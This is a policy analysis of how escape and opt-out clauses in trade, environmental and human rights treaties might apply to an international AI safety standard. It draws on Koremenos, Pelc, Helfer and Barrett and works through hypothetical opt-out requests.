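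This is good evidence that an escape clause can widen and deepen an agreement. The effect may not hold everywhere, since anti-dumping actions seem to have slowed tariff cuts in some developing countries. The evidence also comes from trade, where one member's departure does limited damage. An escape clause might also attract members to an AI standard but still leave the standard worse off if each departure did harm of 30.

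Escape clauses are much less common than withdrawal clauses. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found escape clauses in 19 per cent of the agreements she sampled and withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had neither clause and no end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, describes the sample, a random selection of treaties registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security.

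Koremenos argues that governments fit opt-out and safeguard clauses to the problem they face, and that details such as notice periods and required approval deter opportunism. Her figures suggest that states rarely accept a permanent commitment with no way out. But the figures cover only what governments signed, not how many negotiations failed for lack of a clause or how well a clause worked in a crisis.

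Helfer found that states withdrew from multilateral agreements 1,546 times between 1945 and 2004, but only 191 of the 5,416 agreements he examined lost a member this way. Most exit clauses therefore do the other members no harm in practice.

The self-imposed penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's model has largely disappeared from trade law. Helfer cites the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc's finding that compensation and retaliation under Article XIX declined until they played only "a trivial role". Instead, a government had to show that it met stated conditions, and other governments could challenge its claim at the WTO, as they did when the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002. Pelc calls this an "appeal to exception". An AI standard could likewise penalize departures or examine the reasons for them, but examining them requires a reviewer whose decisions governments accept.

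Pelc's later work gives evidence for both sides. *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) points out that most WTO members could raise their tariffs significantly without breaking their commitments, and that some could more than double their protection overnight. According to one prediction, world trade would fall by $350 billion if they all used this freedom. *The Good News* (2016) notes that they did not, even in the recession that began in 2008.

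However, Pelc's *The Bad News* (2016) finds that escape clauses reduce trade even when nobody uses them, because exporters' uncertainty about whether a market will stay open acts like a tax. Governments also use escape clauses more often after making ambitious commitments. If AI is similar, governments will claim need more often under a strict standard than under a weak one, and a government that expects its rival to opt out may start preparing to do the same.

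Pelc's *The Great Recession and Beyond* (2016) finds, surprisingly, that the loosest exceptions fell into disuse. Governments preferred clauses with conditions attached ("Governments seek paperwork") and almost entirely avoided GATT's national security exception. That was a fair description in 2016. But the exception's wording had not changed when the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2018 and much wider security tariffs in 2025, so the wording was not what had restrained governments.

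### Do the premises hold for AI?

Rosendorff and Milner's argument depends on other members knowing when a state uses the clause. In their model, a state that uses it publicly penalises itself, and the international body only has to confirm this to the other members. A tariff is easy to see because importers pay it. A very large training run is also hard to hide, since it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the resulting model can do or how its owner is using it. A state that can secretly depart from the standard avoids the penalty, so even a gain of 2 is enough to tempt it.

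McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that checking compliance would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which states and companies are unlikely to grant. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges this conflict between transparency and security and proposes that states use AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that would violate a designated treaty. This would reduce the need to monitor each instruction, but other members would still have to verify that a government used only such agents. The design would also add little if the treaty contained a self-judging clause, because an agent that followed the treaty would have to accept its own government's claim of necessity.

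It is also hard to impose a price on a great power. The loss of trade in AI and chips that Trager proposes might ruin a small country, but a country with a huge home market and its own suppliers might feel a nominal price of 5 as only 1, and would then use the clause in ordinary years too. The price would restrain the states with the most advanced AI the least.

Domestic institutions can supply some of the missing restraint. Helfer describes research on governments' use of the emergency provisions, or derogation clauses, in human rights treaties from 1976 to 2007. The governments most likely to use them were stable democracies with strong courts and voters who could remove them from office, and they generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments without these checks generally omitted such details and renewed their emergencies year after year. Helfer concludes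 that "derogation clauses appear to matter least where they are needed most". In an AI agreement, one leading power might have to defend its use of an opt-out in its own courts while another did not.

Harm is often harder to reverse in AI than in trade. A government that has raised a tariff can lower it the next year, and most of the trade will probably return. A government that has trained a model above a compute cap still has the model when its exemption ends. Its engineers keep what they have learned, and someone may already have copied or stolen the model. Yearly expiry worked reasonably well for methyl bromide because a strawberry grower who lost the exemption had no more gas. For an AI model, an exemption would need to say who keeps the model afterwards and how others can check that no copies remain. By contrast, a government that stops reporting AI incidents for a year can resume,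 and may be able to report the ones it missed.

The last premise is that needs do not arise everywhere at once. If ten states each have a real need one year in ten, on average one departs each year while the other nine keep following the standard. Rosendorff and Milner assume for simplicity that the pressures on each country are independent, but say that their main result does not depend on this. The recession that began in 2008 supports them, since it hit most of the world together and governments still showed restraint.

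With AI, however, one state's opt-out may give another a genuine need to opt out. If China trained a more powerful model under an opt-out, the value to the United States of doing the same might rise from 2 to 10. A penalty of 5 for opting out would no longer deter the United States, and its departure would alarm other governments. Even if the first state's reason was only a pretext, every state that followed could be sincere, and the standard would still collapse.

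### Rules that are only as strong as the weakest member

The harm from one opt-out also depends on what kind of benefit the rule provides. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* distinguishes global public goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states from those that depend on the states that contribute the least. Protecting the ozone layer is the first kind, and Canada's last exemption for methyl bromide added very little to the world total. Eradicating a disease is the second kind, because one country that fails to vaccinate can reinfect the rest.

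An AI standard would probably contain rules of both kinds. If ten states report AI accidents to one another and one of them stops, the other nine still learn from one another's reports.

When several states hold copies of a dangerous model, one state's opt-out from security rules can sharply raise the overall risk of theft. Suppose ten states each hold a copy and guard it well enough to keep its risk of theft at 1 per cent a year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is then about 10 per cent. If one state opts out and its own risk rises to 30 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 36 per cent, even though the other nine states have changed nothing.

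An opt-out would do the most damage to a ban on AI that nobody can control, if MIRI is right that a single such system could endanger everyone. People who think AI does most of its damage gradually, through fraud, lost jobs or many small accidents, will care more about countries' combined effort and have less reason to fear an opt-out. Much of the disagreement about opt-outs is therefore about how AI is likely to cause harm.

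Barrett also describes goods that one state, or a few, can supply for everyone. Safety research is partly like this, since a working method can help every country once published. An opt-out from a duty to fund such research would be unfair to those who pay, but it would not be dangerous in itself as long as enough money remained.

Negotiators should therefore decide rule by rule whether to allow departures. A single clause for the whole standard would be too lenient on the security of dangerous models and needlessly strict on accident reports.

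### The case for allowing opt-outs

A government that is refused an opt-out from a rule it cannot accept may stay outside the standard entirely, and then it owes the members no reports, inspections or security measures. If one country's noncompliance is enough to defeat a rule, a country that never joins can do as much damage as a member with an exemption. A member with a limited exemption is still bound by the other rules, and the other members have a regular occasion to question it.

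A lawful departure from the standard is also better than a secret one. McBride and Thierer argue against AI safety treaties on the grounds that nations cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is threatened. If they are right, that is also a reason to give a threatened government a legal alternative. If the government declares that it will train one model at twice the cap by March, other members can ask why, suggest something safer and prepare. They may find out about a secret training run only after something has gone wrong.

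The majority may have chosen a bad rule. For example, a compute cap restricts models by the computing power that goes into them rather than by how dangerous they are, so it could block a harmless medical model and permit a smaller one that is very good at designing toxins. A state that departs from an AI standard and publishes its results could help the others correct the standard, much as Denmark's data on nitrite fed into the EU's review. This is a strong argument for allowing stricter rules, and for allowing looser ones when a failed experiment would do limited damage, but a poor argument for allowing experiments that nobody could stop.

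Some governments will also have real defensive needs. If hackers are using advanced AI to attack a country's hospitals and power stations, the other members cannot expect it to wait for their annual meeting, and they would be wrong to treat its request to opt out as a trade barrier just because a domestic company would build the defence.

The argument about membership is the hardest to answer, because it applies even when the harm from each departure is 30. But it holds only if the state would really stay out or leave, and governments have good reason to exaggerate their willingness to do so, since a threat to leave can win concessions, as North Korea's did in 1994. Members should ask what the state would lose outside the agreement, and whether they could increase that loss, before they grant an exemption.

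### A security order with commercial effects

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that, on security grounds, it needed a licence to provide its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mondaq (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate American users from foreign ones in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone. No international AI standard was involved, but a government could use a security clause in such a standard to defend a similar measure.

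The security concern was plausible. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that the company's chief executive told the treasury secretary. According to Mondaq, the fear was that people could use Fable to create cybersecurity threats.

But Amazon develops AI models too, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had tested the claim. Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. Rasser writes that an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, although his criticism of the process does not depend on that suspicion.

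The order matched the danger only loosely, because it restricted only foreigners, and an American criminal could exploit weak safeguards just as easily. Milder measures also seem to have been possible. On 26 June the department gave a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. If access for vetted users was safe after two weeks, it might have been safe on the first day, unless Anthropic had fixed something important in between.

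Businesses elsewhere lost a tool that some of them depended on. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the American government, saying the loss of access had significantly affected its business. The legal basis is also disputed, because software that a foreigner uses on an American server never leaves the United States.

None of this proves protectionism. The order hurt a leading American company and its customers, which suggests that protecting home industry was not the aim, though it may have helped that company's American rivals. The case does show that a stricter rule can do considerable harm abroad when the rest of the world depends on one country's models. The people affected were foreign buyers, rather than the foreign exporters who are usually assumed to bear most of the inconvenience when a country adopts stricter rules than the shared standard.

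Rasser proposes a permanent American agency to review the security of AI models, with its own emergency powers, protection against capture by industry and, eventually, mutual recognition with allies. He argues that the existing system already lets one company's unverified claims determine what happens to another. Political pressure would remain, but the agency would have to record the danger, who had checked it and which milder measures it had considered. Other governments would need those records to judge whether an opt-out was genuine.

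### Four requests

Reviewers could ask the same questions about every request to opt out of an AI standard. Is there evidence of a real need? Would a milder measure meet it? Would domestic and foreign firms be treated the same? Who decides, and how long would the opt-out last? The table shows these questions applied to four hypothetical requests.

| Request | Need and evidence | Milder alternative | Home and foreign firms | Decision and duration |
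|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules that also shut out foreign models | A documented danger, even if scientists disagree about its size | Recognise equivalent foreign tests | Must face the same test | The state may act at once; a panel reviews complaints |
| A model above the cap to defend against cyberattack | Records of attacks, which reviewers see in confidence | Existing models, or help from other members | No company may sell the model | A panel approves one training run in advance |
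| A permanent exemption for military laboratories | A general appeal to security | Inspections that protect secrets | Home defence contractors gain an advantage | Refuse; consider narrower terms with an end date |
| A delay so that home developers can catch up | Commercial | Cheaper testing or a longer deadline for all small developers | Only home firms benefit | Refuse |

As an example of a stricter rule, suppose India required every AI model on its market to pass a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and the only approved laboratory accepted only models stored on Indian servers. Two Indian models pass, and foreign models disappear from the market. The test may well be justified, but the storage condition has no obvious connection to biology. Such a condition is one of the signs of disguised protectionism that trade tribunals look for, and a panel could strike it down while leaving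 the test in place.

*The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) proposes a more lenient test, under which a measure would qualify if its main motive was permitted, even if it also protected home industry. It argues that existing tests constrain domestic politics too much because many important policies have mixed motives. A government may need the support of local companies to pass a safety law at all. But the Indian storage condition might survive under this test, even though it makes nobody safer. Reviewing the rule part by part seems better for AI, since it keeps the protection and removes only the favour to local companies.

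The request for a defensive model is the hardest to judge because both the need and the danger may be real. Suppose Poland reports that hackers with advanced AI have shut down several hospitals, and asks to train a model at five times the cap. A model that can find weaknesses in hospital software can also be used to attack hospitals elsewhere, so the harm to others could be far greater than the benefit to Poland. Training might also take months, so the model could not stop an attack already under way.

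Access to an existing model would help sooner. In April 2026, under a programme called Glasswing, Anthropic gave a version of Mythos to the American government and a few dozen trusted companies. The model reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Other members could offer Poland similar access within days. Poland could use it immediately and explain afterwards, as under the Montreal Protocol's emergency rule for methyl bromide.

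This would not be enough if the attackers came from outside the agreement and had a model that no member could match under the cap. In that case, all the members would have the same need, and training one defensive model together, under supervision, would be safer than each training its own. If a panel did let Poland proceed alone, the permission should cover a single training run in a monitored facility. Poland should have to share the software fixes with everyone and hand over or delete the model once the threat had passed.

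A permanent exemption for military laboratories would be much broader. The government would not have to identify a threat, and it could decide what counted as a military laboratory. A company could train a model under a defence contract and later sell a civilian version that its foreign competitors were forbidden to build. Inspectors can check military laboratories and still protect their secrets, for example by measuring how much computing power a facility uses without seeing what the model is for.

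The best argument for the exemption is that the United States and China might refuse to join without it. An agreement that covered only civilian AI could still be worthwhile for accident reports and consumer protection, but it would be a weak defence against uncontrollable AI because it would leave out some of the most secret work in the two most capable countries. A better compromise would be to exempt how armed forces use their models but keep the limit on training them, and to let the exemption lapse after a few years unless the members renew it.

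In the last request, a government asks for a delay without citing any danger. The complaint may still be fair, because market leaders can more easily afford expensive safety tests. The Montreal Protocol dealt with unequal starting points by giving all developing countries extra time, which is different from letting one government postpone a rule for its own producers. An AI standard could similarly give small developers in every country cheaper testing and a later deadline, as long as their models are well below the level considered dangerous. A government worried about fairness should welcome this offer, but one that mainly wants its own companies to catch up will probably turn it down because foreign start-ups would benefit too.
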